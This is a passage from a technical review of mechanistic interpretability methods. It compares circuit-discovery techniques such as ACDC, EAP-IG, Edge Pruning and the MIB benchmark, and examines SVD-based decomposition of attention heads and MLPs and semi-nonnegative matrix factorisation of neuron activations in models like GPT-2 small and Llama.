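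ACDC discards whichever unit it tests first, then keeps the other because the output now depends on it. Conmy and colleagues saw this in a one-layer transformer they built to contain this gate, where ACDC found one of the two heads and a gradient-based ranking found neither. EAP-IG should do better. If both units rise steadily from 0 to 1 along the path between the prompts, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each unit scores 0.5 (or 0.4 with five steps).

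A circuit that contains only one of the two units is faithful but fails the completeness test of Wang and colleagues.

### Edge Pruning: learning which edges to keep

One way round single-edge scores is to adjust all the edges together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give each edge from j to i a mask z between 0 and 1, and feed component i the mixture

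Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · ỹⱼ]

where yⱼ is component j's output in the current run and ỹⱼ its output on the changed prompt. At z = 1 the edge is intact and at z = 0 it is gone. The model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

KL(model, circuit) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Here s is the current sparsity (the share of edges removed), and t is a target sparsity that rises during training. The two λ coefficients also change during training to keep pushing s towards t. At the end, a threshold sets each mask to 0 or 1.

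The masks interact during training, so the method can detect that removing x and y together does damage. It may still drop one of them, because doing so increases sparsity without reducing fidelity.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts from 30 templates. Each circuit kept 3.4% of the model's edges, or about 1,100.

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
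|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Choosing at random between the two names gives a KL divergence of about 0.69, so ACDC's circuit did worse than chance at this size. Edge Pruning's circuit at 98.8% sparsity (roughly 400 edges) matched an ACDC circuit at 96.8%, which has 2.65 times as many edges. The methods were much closer on a single-template version of IOI, which suggests that scoring edges one at a time works acceptably when the prompts are uniform. The comparison used plain EAP, so it does not show how Edge Pruning compares with EAP-IG.

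The main drawback is memory use. Each component receives its own mixture of inputs, so the program has to store every earlier output separately instead of keeping one running sum. Pruning CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, required 32 H100 GPUs.

### Filtering with attribution, then pruning

EAP is fast and Edge Pruning is accurate, so Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, combined them. They score all the edges with EAP, discard only those with very low scores, and use the remaining scores as starting values for Edge Pruning's masks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of the edges removed, the results were:

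| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | – | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 s |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 s |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning for nearly the same fidelity. Accuracy here means agreement with the hand-found circuit.

Gu and colleagues also looked at the S-inhibition heads, which act through the name movers and get low individual attribution scores. At high sparsity, EAP alone lost some of these heads, while the hybrid kept all four (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). This supports using attribution only as a loose filter, but it is weaker evidence for combining the two methods, because they show a comparison only with EAP, and Edge Pruning alone may keep the same heads. A stricter filter would also lose the heads permanently, since the second stage cannot restore edges discarded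 by the first. They had not tuned the filter's threshold and tested only this task and model.

### Masking blocks, heads and neurons together

Edge methods usually treat an MLP as one node, although an MLP in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons. Splitting it into neurons would multiply the number of edges enormously. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, avoid this by masking nodes instead. They train masks for attention blocks, MLP blocks, heads and individual neurons at the same time, each mixing a node's normal activation with its activation on a changed prompt. Removing a block removes everything inside it. The loss is

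(1 − λ)(KL + task loss) + λ · (expected number of nodes kept)

The task loss is zero once the right answer's score exceeds the wrong one's by a set margin. GPT-2 small needs only 55,465 masks.

| On IOI | EAP | Edge Pruning | Node pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads kept, of 144 | 116 | 82 | 34 |
| MLP blocks kept, of 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| MLP neurons kept, of 36,864 | all | all | about 9,700 |
| KL | 2.447 | 0.169 | 0.466 |
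| Logit difference | −0.181 | 3.618 | 5.012 |
| Time | 21 s | 2,756 s | 350 s |
| Memory | 72.8 GB | 33.4 GB | 6.3 GB |

The node circuit is much smaller by this count, but the count is biased in its favour because an edge method is counted as removing a head only if the head ends up cut off from the rest of the circuit, and it never tries to remove neurons. The node circuit also has a higher KL divergence from the full model than Edge Pruning's circuit, though it favours the right name more strongly. The task loss rewards favouring the right name, whether or not the full model does so to the same degree. Conmy and colleagues had warned about this after finding that circuits tuned to a task score could do the task better than the model they were meant to explain.

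The reported times for the two edge methods are identical to those that Bhaskar and colleagues published for an H100, so the speed comparison may use times from different hardware. The memory saving is easier to accept because the method doesn't store a separate copy of every earlier output. This saving let Haider and colleagues prune Llama-3.1-8B on a single 40 GB GPU. Their IOI circuit for that model kept 9% of the heads and 72% of the MLP blocks.

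Node masks do not identify which surviving nodes pass information to which others. The IOI circuit found with these masks in GPT-2 small also differs from the one found by hand. It keeps no attention in layers 1, 6, 8 and 11, so it lacks heads 8.6 and 8.10, two of the S-inhibition heads that the hybrid method preserved.

### The MIB benchmark

Scores from separate papers are hard to compare. For the same model, EAP's IOI circuit has a logit difference of 3.13 in Gu and colleagues' table and −0.181 in Haider and colleagues' table. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes the prompts, the changed prompts, the models and the metrics to remove such differences. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and has a private test set.

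It grades a method on circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges. The benchmark computes two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR rewards circuits that do the task well, even better than the model. CMD measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the model's, so 0 is best, and it is the more suitable of the two for judging explanations. The table gives CMD on IOI. Its last two rows come from a 2025 competition on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition.

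| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Node attribution with IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Learned edge mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | – |
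| Stable-sign edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Averaged over all tasks, EAP-IG came first among the original entries. Patching every edge did badly on Qwen, even though it computes exactly what EAP approximates. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because the method is slow, so they ran it on fewer prompts, and because exact scores for single edges may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. Methods that learn a mask do evaluate edges together, but they did not come first either.

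Node methods scored poorly partly because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. Scores also depend on the replacement value used in the search. On GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 when the search replaced activations with ones from changed prompts, as the test does, and 0.29 when it replaced them with averages.

CMD gives every percentage point of edges equal weight, so the near-ties in the table hide differences between small circuits. Circuits that recovered nothing at 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards would score about 0.03, the same as EAP on GPT-2 small. EAP can therefore score well on CMD and still fail at the 3.4% of edges that Bhaskar and colleagues tested. For a reader who wants a circuit of a few hundred edges, faithfulness at that size is more useful than CMD.

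In the competition, the hybrid ensemble averaged the scores of three EAP variants and a version of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores. It had the best CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, 2.43 compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. The other entry in the table rescored the edges on resampled data and dropped those whose sign was unstable. It achieved especially good CMD scores. Arad and colleagues name no overall winner because the best method depends on the metric. They did not compare running times. Neither set of results includes ACDC or multi-granular node pruning.

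EAP-IG has become the usual starting point. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a library of thirteen discovery algorithms, recommends it as the default and keeps ACDC as a slower check that needs no linear approximation. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), still presents ACDC and EAP as the way to trace circuits. Edge Pruning is now used mainly in combination with attribution. CircuitKIT's own mask-learning method, IBCircuit, is practical because it needs no changed prompts. *MechRL* (2026) trains a single pruning policy on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small, then applies it without further training to a behaviour that was not in the training set.

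### Small circuits that are still hard to read

ACDC automates only the patching stage of circuit analysis. After the search, a researcher still has to work out what each remaining component does, as Wang and colleagues did for the IOI heads.

That work grows quickly with the model. In CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits for evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and False". One used 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges and reached 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. With worked examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.25%, compared with 89.25%. The two circuits share 653 edges, which suggests a common mechanism. The researchers examined only a small region by hand and left the full explanation to future work. They add that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent how the full model computes its answer.

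Pruning individual neurons does not solve this, because it does not change what the remaining neurons respond to. The node-pruned IOI circuit still has about 9,700 MLP neurons, and any that were polysemantic before pruning still are. The task's prompts may involve only one of a neuron's meanings, but the selection score does not show which one.

One response is to change the units before pruning. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) prunes the features of cross-layer transcoders instead of edges between modules. Whether new units help depends on the purpose, and a second part of MIB gives a reason for caution. It tests whether researchers can find the part of an activation vector that carries a given variable, such as a city's continent, and change the model's answer by swapping only that part. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping selected sparse autoencoder features gave the expected answer 64% of the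 time on average across layers, compared with 68% for selected raw dimensions of the same vectors and 75% for directions trained specifically for the variable. The test measures control over the model's answers but not whether the features are readable to a person.

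## Singular value decomposition of attention heads and MLP weights

The cheapest way to get new units is to compute them from the model's weights. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard operation in linear algebra, does this exactly and without any training. It writes a matrix W of rank r as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The u vectors have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another, and so do the v vectors. The singular values σ are positive and run from largest to smallest. Each term is a rank-one matrix, which measures how much of the direction v the input contains, multiplies that number by σ, and writes the result along u. For example, the matrix with rows (1.8, 2.4) and (0.8, −0.6) has two parts:

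| Part | Reads | σ | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | (0, 1) |

For the input (1, 2), the first part reads 2.2 and writes (6.6, 0), and the second reads −0.4 and writes (0, −0.4). The whole matrix returns the sum of the two outputs, (6.6, −0.4).

The earlier PCA of the two-neuron data was an SVD of activations. The methods below decompose weights instead, so they need no data to define their units. SVD also requires the singular vectors to be orthogonal, which removes the freedom to rotate the factors. If no two singular values are equal, the singular vectors are unique apart from their signs. This makes them reproducible, but it is not evidence that they are meaningful.

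### Splitting an attention score

A head's attention score depends on two tokens, the destination i, where the head writes, and the source j, where it looks. If Ω is the product of the head's query and key weights, the score is

xᵢᵀΩxⱼ = Σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · xⱼ)

Part k now reads one direction at each of the two tokens, and contributes much to the score only if both tokens have a large component along their direction, so which parts matter depends on the tokens. In the small matrix above, the destination (0, 1) and the source (2, −1) have a score of 2.2, which comes entirely from the second part even though that part has the smaller singular value.

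Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applied this to GPT-2 small, where each head's Ω has 64 parts. SVD factorises Ω, and a simple rule then selects parts for each pair of tokens. The rule discards the largest set of parts whose contributions sum to zero or less as noise, and keeps the rest as signal. If the contributions were 9, 5, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −2, the first two parts would be signal and the last four noise, because the last four sum to −1 and adding the 5 would make the sum positive.

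On IOI prompts, the signal typically had 20 parts or fewer, and often two or three. The number fits each head's function. The previous token head 4.11 mostly uses one part, the S-inhibition head 8.6 uses about six, and the duplicate token head 3.0 uses many, as expected for a head that has to compare whole tokens. Scores were also sparse on 256 ordinary text excerpts, so the sparsity is not specific to IOI.

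### Tracing the signals upstream

Once the relevant directions are known, one can ask which earlier heads wrote along them. If an earlier head adds the vector o at the destination token, Franco and Crovella define its contribution as

Σ √σₖ (uₖ · o), summed over the signal parts k

and use v instead of u at the source token. The square root divides each singular value equally between the two tokens. For each token, they keep the smallest set of heads that supplies at least 70% of the total contribution, then repeat the procedure on those heads. They follow only heads that put more than half of their attention on one source token, and they ignore attention to the first token of the prompt, where heads tend to put their attention when they have nothing to move. The whole trace takes one forward pass per prompt, with no changed prompts and no patching.

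Much of the method's ability to pick out the known earlier heads comes from selecting parts. When the researchers used all 64 parts for the name movers 9.9 and 10.0, many earlier heads scored highly and the known ones did not stand out. With only the signal parts, head 8.6 stood out for both name movers, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 stood out for 9.9.

The traces started at the three name movers on 256 IOI prompts. Edges that appeared more than 170 times connected 21 heads, 11 of which belong to the circuit found by hand. Only 16 heads of that circuit could appear, since a trace that runs backwards from the name movers never reaches the backup and negative heads. Precision is therefore 0.52, and recall against those 16 heads is 0.69. Both figures somewhat overstate how well the search did, because the 16 include the three heads where it began. If all three are among the 11, the search found eight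 of the 13 remaining heads, along with ten heads outside the circuit. This is still far better than chance, since 18 heads drawn at random from the layers searched would include about two of the 13.

The hand-found circuit may have wrongly left out some of the additional heads. Head 2.8 attends to the verb ("gave") and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6, and cutting its outgoing edges affected performance on the task. Head 4.3 attends to the final preposition and the token before it. The trace also shows that, very early in the network, the indirect object's token acquires the features that make the name movers attend to it. It shows the redundant routes between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers as a lattice.

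### Editing a few directions

Franco and Crovella tested an edge causally by subtracting the part of the upstream head's output that lies in the signal directions, or by adding it a second time. They made each edit either globally, in the upstream head's output, or locally, at the downstream head's input. The changes were very small. After a local edit, the residual stream vector usually had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original, and its length changed by less than 1%.

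Subtracting the signal lowered the logit difference for almost all the edges tested, and adding it raised the logit difference. Edges with larger contributions generally had larger effects. The effects of cutting edges together often added up when the edges were on parallel routes, but often did not when they followed one another on the same route.

The edges into name mover 9.6 were an exception. Local subtraction reduced the head's attention to the indirect object, as expected, but the model's performance improved, and it improved more when attention fell further. Global subtraction of the same signals made performance worse. The trace correctly identified what makes 9.6 attend to the indirect object, but it did not establish how that attention affects the model's answer.

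This limit applies to any decomposition of Ω, because Ω determines where a head attends, not what it copies from there. The 2024 method also leaves out the MLPs and all negative contributions, although Franco and Crovella observed that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not attend.

### From scores to attention weights

A head converts its scores into attention weights with a softmax, so a source token with a high score can still get little attention if other tokens score higher. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) therefore restated the problem as finding the smallest set of components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended if those components had not written to that subspace. In place of the softmax, Franco and Crovella used relative attention, which their poster, *Why do attention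 heads attend where they do?*, defines as the score of one source token minus the average score of the others. Relative attention is linear, so it still splits into SVD parts, and it is positive whenever a token gets more than an equal share of attention.

The converse does not hold. With scores of 1, 5 and −10, the first token has a relative attention of 3.5 but receives under 2% of the weight, because the second token takes nearly all of it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reports that the linear measure brought spurious components into the traces, and its method, ACC++, works with the true weights. Each candidate signal is one upstream component writing along one singular direction. ACC++ ranks the candidates by integrated gradients and removes them from the top until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The resulting IOI graphs are much smaller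 than those of the 2025 method, ACC (means per prompt):

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

ACC++ stops removing signals once the attention weight falls, so its graph contains enough signals to break each head's attention, but perhaps not all the signals that produce it. If either of two signals is enough to attract attention, ACC++ has to remove both before the weight falls, so it finds both, whereas scores for single edges would miss them. If the head needs both signals together, removing one is enough, and the other can be left out of the graph.

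Most of the signals use a single singular direction, which makes them feasible to describe in words. A language model wrote a description of each signal from the texts that activate it most, and a judge model checked whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A description only has to fit better than chance to pass, and the judge's median accuracy was 0.70 for GPT-2's signals, compared with 0.76 for sparse autoencoder features in an earlier study.

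The descriptions help explain why name mover 9.9 receives different signals on ABBA and BABA prompts, a difference that a list of heads would barely show. In the BABA prompt "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, head 8.6 writes the same feature at "to", and 9.9 matches the two. In an ABBA prompt the indirect object comes first, so 9.9 can't use that cue and relies on more general signs of parallel structure.

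### Why singular vectors might match features

The definition of SVD doesn't refer to meaning, so any alignment between a head's singular vectors and features needs an explanation. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied this alignment in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, using a toy model that learns to store 20 features in ten dimensions. At the same time, its one attention head learns to attend whenever feature A is in the destination token and feature B is in the source token. After training, the head's matrix Ω had one large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along A and B. The other features had moved to right angles with both. When the model had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 such pairs, all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors.

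They also proved a version of the result. If a head should attend exactly when feature x meets feature y, the trained Ω has rank one and its singular vectors are proportional to

Σ_X⁻¹x and Σ_Y⁻¹y

where Σ_X and Σ_Y describe how the features in each token spread over the space. If the features spread evenly in all directions, the singular vectors are exactly x and y. In GPT-2 they do not spread evenly, to judge by sparse autoencoder features. When the researchers froze a similarly uneven set of features in the toy model, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. They count this as good alignment, though a cosine of 0.75 is an angle of about 41°.

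The true features of real models are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested whether a few parts account for most of a head's attention, as they should if alignment holds. In Pythia-160M's IOI heads, one to four parts were typically enough by the end of training. A few dominant singular values cannot explain this sparsity, because it disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, and the largest contributions often came from parts with small singular values. The result favours the SVD directions over arbitrary ones, but it does not show that each direction corresponds to a feature.

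The toy model also has only one head, so its features can be arranged to fit that head's orthogonal singular vectors. In a transformer, many heads and MLPs read the same residual stream, and an arrangement that fits one head may not fit another.

### Detectors and effectors in the MLPs

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) extended the decomposition to what heads copy and to both MLP matrices. They trained a mask for each rank-one part, much as Edge Pruning does for each edge. On IOI, a sparse set of directions closely reproduced the model's behaviour, and single heads such as the name movers contained several subfunctions along different directions. In a pronoun task, scaling individual directions reliably moved the prediction between "he" and "she". The decomposition provides these directions without training, but the masks that select among them must be trained.

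Native Network Anatomy (NaNA), the method of Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, avoids that step. It applies SVD to the MLP weight matrices and treats each part as a detector that responds to a pattern in its input and an effector that writes a fixed vector in proportion. It then ranks the parts by their direct contribution to the model's prediction. For the MLP's output matrix, and leaving aside the final normalisation, a direct contribution to the score of a token t has the form

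(vₖ · a) σₖ (uₖ · wₜ)

where a holds the activations of the MLP's neurons and wₜ is the direction from which the model reads the score of t. The first factor is how strongly the detector responds on this prompt, and the last is how far the effector points towards the token.

In the GPT-2 family, NaNA identified the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train sparse autoencoders or cross-layer transcoders. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* that a few top-ranked parts are enough to recover the prediction of the target token. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because ranking parts by how much they raise one token's score and then checking that same token makes success more likely. Similarly, circuits tuned to a task score can outperform the model they are meant to explain. Parts that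 work through later layers, such as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, also get low direct scores.

The nonlinearity between the two MLP matrices also complicates decomposing the input matrix. Its parts all feed the same neurons, and each neuron applies its nonlinearity to their sum, so the effect of one part depends on which others are active. This problem doesn't arise for the output matrix, because each of its parts adds its vector to the residual stream independently.

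### Too few units, with too many connections

SVD reproduces the weights exactly, which a learned dictionary is not guaranteed to do, but it cannot produce more parts than the matrix's rank. An MLP matrix in GPT-2 small connects 768 residual stream dimensions with 3,072 neurons, so it has at most 768 parts. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the layer may handle far more features than that, in which case some parts must mix several features.

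SVD can fail badly at separating features, as the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found shows. SVD splits a matrix that stores five features of equal length as a regular pentagon into only two parts. The two singular values are also equal, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane are equally valid, whether or not they match a feature. Attention heads have a similar limit. When Franco and colleagues gave their toy head more features to detect than it had dimensions, most singular vectors still matched a feature, but the least important features had to share singular vectors.

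Another objection, from Yan and colleagues, is that a circuit with few parts can still have many connections. Each part of a GPT-2 small MLP matrix generally involves all 768 residual dimensions and all 3,072 neurons, for a total of 3,840 connections, so a circuit of ten parts has 38,400. In their tests, exact SVD needed more connections than sparse factors to preserve the same behaviour.

This matters more for connections to neurons than for connections to the residual stream. The axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, so a direction with nonzero components along all 768 of them may still be a single clean feature. The neuron axes are meaningful because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. A detector that reads thousands of neurons is therefore hard to explain in terms of what those neurons do, even if its output has a simple description.

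## Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation of MLP activations

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) factorises a layer's activations but does not select features. It finds small groups of neurons that activate together, rather than splitting weights into parts that involve every neuron.

### Adding without subtracting

SNMF is a relaxed form of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Neither NMF factor has negative entries, so NMF describes each data point by adding features, never subtracting them. This makes each feature easier to read on its own, because no other feature can cancel what it contributes. On photographs of faces, NMF finds features that look like eyes, noses and mouths, while PCA finds distorted whole faces and has to add and subtract many of them to describe one person. On some data, however, NMF features also describe wholes rather than parts, and the usual remedy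 is to require the factors to be sparse too.

NMF also requires non-negative data. ReLU neurons meet this requirement, but those in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma can have negative activations. Barez and colleagues warn that preprocessing activations to make them non-negative may distort their structure.

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, proposed a version for data of mixed sign, SNMF, in which only the coefficients must be non-negative. They derived it from k-means clustering, which replaces each data point with the average of its cluster. Written as a factorisation, k-means gives each point a coefficient of 1 for its own cluster and 0 for the rest. SNMF allows any non-negative coefficients, so a point can belong to several clusters to different degrees. In a small example with two features, SNMF's error was 0.27944, barely above the 0.27940 of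 SVD, which gives the smallest error possible with two features. SNMF's features can contain negative numbers, so they can partly cancel one another at a given neuron, which makes them somewhat harder to read than non-negative features.

Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) had earlier applied the method to a language model's activations in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*. They collected an image-captioning model's residual stream vectors for one word, such as "dog", and factorised them into 20 features. They also penalised large coefficients, because they expected only a few concepts to be present in any one image.

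### Factorising a layer's neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied SNMF to MLP neurons. They run text through a model, store one layer's neuron activations in a matrix A with one column per token, and factorise it as

A ≈ ZY, with Y ≥ 0

Each column of Z is a feature that assigns a weight to every neuron, and Y holds the coefficients. (In the two-neuron example, each row was an input, so Z held the coefficients and Y held the features.) The number of features, k, is fixed in advance.

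The algorithm starts from random numbers and alternates between two updates. With Y fixed, the best Z has a closed form, apart from a small constant λ that keeps the calculation stable:

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

With Z fixed, the algorithm multiplies each entry of Y by a correction:

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

Here ⊙, the division and the square root work entry by entry, [M]₊ keeps the positive entries of M, and [M]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones. The numerator minus the denominator equals ZᵀA − ZᵀZY, which is how well a feature matches a token's activations minus how well it matches their current reconstruction. A coefficient therefore grows if its feature is underused and shrinks if it is overused. The correction factor is never negative, so Y stays non-negative.

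In every round, a winner-take-all step also keeps the largest p% of each feature's weights by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. Shafran and colleagues used 1% for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B and 5% for GPT-2 small. Each feature therefore has nonzero weights on about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer, or about 154 of the 3,072 in a GPT-2 small layer. Ding and colleagues proved that their two updates never increase the error, but the winner-take-all step can increase it by removing weights.

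The winner-take-all step also affects which features the method can find. In the two-neuron example, NMF determined B uniquely. SNMF does not, because (−1, 1) could replace B, and input 2 would then be half of (−1, 1) plus half of A. Allowing only one neuron per feature removes this ambiguity, but the method then returns the two raw neurons instead of A and B. The winner-take-all step limits how many neurons a feature uses, whereas sparse coding and the penalty of Parekh and colleagues limit how many features an input uses.

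Shafran and colleagues compared random starting values with ones from k-means and SVD. All three led to similar scores on their tests, but k-means needed about 1,500 rounds and random values about 3,300. The three starts could still lead to different features despite the similar average scores.

### From neurons to tokens

The MLP's output matrix, written W₂ earlier and W_V by Shafran and colleagues, turns a feature zᵢ into a direction in the residual stream:

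fᵢ = W_V zᵢ

The vector fᵢ is the sum of the output vectors of the feature's neurons, each multiplied by the neuron's weight in the feature. Because the output matrix is linear, the layer's output at token t, ignoring the bias, is approximately the sum of Yᵢₜfᵢ over all features.

Row i of Y records how strongly feature i is present at each token in the dataset, so the highest entries show what the feature responds to. For one feature in Llama, the top contexts contained "resonates", "resonating" and "resonate". For another, they contained "enacted", "establishing" and "implement".

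Shafran and colleagues call this link to the tokens a fundamental advantage over sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which use a learned network to compute each feature's activation. It seems to be mostly a convenience, since one can also record an SAE's activations on its training text. An SAE can also process new text directly. Y covers only the tokens in the original dataset, so for a new token one has to fit new coefficients or use a substitute such as cosine similarity.

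### Testing whether features detect concepts

For the main tests, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten training sentences for each of 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. Shafran and colleagues factorised the activations from these 200 sentences with k between 100 and 400.

GPT-4o-mini then described each feature from its top tokens, and wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For every sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any token's activations. They averaged these values over each set of five and calculated the concept detection score

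S_CD = log(ā_activating / ā_neutral)

If the averages are 0.30 and 0.10, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means the feature responds equally to both sets.

More than 75% of SNMF features scored above zero across the layers and models tested. The average score in Llama was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last layer. With natural logarithms, these scores correspond to typical ratios of about 20, 2.2 and 1.6, so the features in the last layer distinguish their concepts only weakly. Increasing the number of features usually improved the scores, but it lowered them in layer 12 of Gemma.

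A feature can easily score above zero. The score also doesn't reflect the size of the response, so similarities of 0.03 and 0.01 give the same result as 0.6 and 0.2. It doesn't measure whether the feature also responds strongly to unrelated concepts, which the FADE scoring scheme measures separately as purity.

SNMF features scored about as well as those of large public SAEs, and sometimes better. But each method was tested on its own descriptions, which came from different texts, so some of the difference may reflect how easy the concepts were to trigger. SNMF also scored better than SAEs with 100 features trained on the same 200 sentences. The researchers trained 252 of these SAEs to find good settings, but they still trained poorly on so little data, and many of their features never activated or activated too often. The result favours SNMF when data are scarce, but is little evidence about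 SAEs trained at their usual scale.

### Steering the model with a feature

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether a feature can change what a model writes. They gave Llama and Gemma the prompt "I think that" and amplified one feature at a time, using seven strengths and both signs. They sampled eight continuations for each combination, or 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini rated the text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the described concept and from 0 to 2 on fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the feature's best setting.

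SNMF with 100 features beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. But steering was weak in absolute terms. On a scale with a maximum of 2, SNMF's average score in Llama was 0.10 in the first layer and peaked at 0.45 in layer 23. The ratings seem reasonable, as they correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on 50 examples.

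In later layers, the way features were described gave SNMF and the SAEs an advantage over difference-in-means. GPT-4o-mini described each feature in these layers from the tokens whose scores its direction most directly raises or lowers. A feature that promotes words about music is therefore labelled "music", and it passes if it makes the model write about music. Difference-in-means had to recover the same concept from 72 example sentences and 72 neutral ones. This advantage does not explain why SNMF beat the SAEs, because their features were described in the same way.

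The steering results support using few neurons per feature. Keeping 1% of neurons gave higher average scores than keeping 5% or 10% in all five Llama layers tested. The paper reports that 1% is also best for detection, but in its results 10% scored slightly higher in four of six layers.

### Weekdays, weekends and broader groups

SNMF can also be applied to its own features. After factorising A into Z₀Y₀, Shafran and colleagues factorised Z₀ into a smaller set of features Z₁ with coefficients Y₁, and so on, using 400, 200, 100 and 50 features at successive levels. They then adjusted all the factors together to reconstruct A. On 200 sentences about time in GPT-2 small, features for individual days merged into broader ones, including one for the weekend, and then into a feature for days of the week. The reverse happens as SAEs get larger, with one feature of a small SAE corresponding to several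 more specific features in a larger one.

The features for the seven days shared a core set of neurons, and Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the other days. To test what the neurons do, the researchers amplified the shared neurons and each day's exclusive neurons in GPT-2 large and measured how the model's score for each day's name changed.

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Change for the other six days |
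|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared by all days | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day | – |

The exclusive neurons clearly separate the days. The evidence that the shared neurons represent weekdays in general is weaker, because the test tracked only the names of days. Raising every token's score by five would not change the model's predictions, so the test would also need to track other words, such as the names of months.

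Shafran and colleagues ran a broader test on 873 sentences about objects and their parts or members. They checked how many of the ten tokens that each narrower feature promotes most were also among the 50 that its broad feature promotes most. The overlap was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for unrelated features. They conclude that the hierarchy is a property of the MLP and not an artefact of SNMF.

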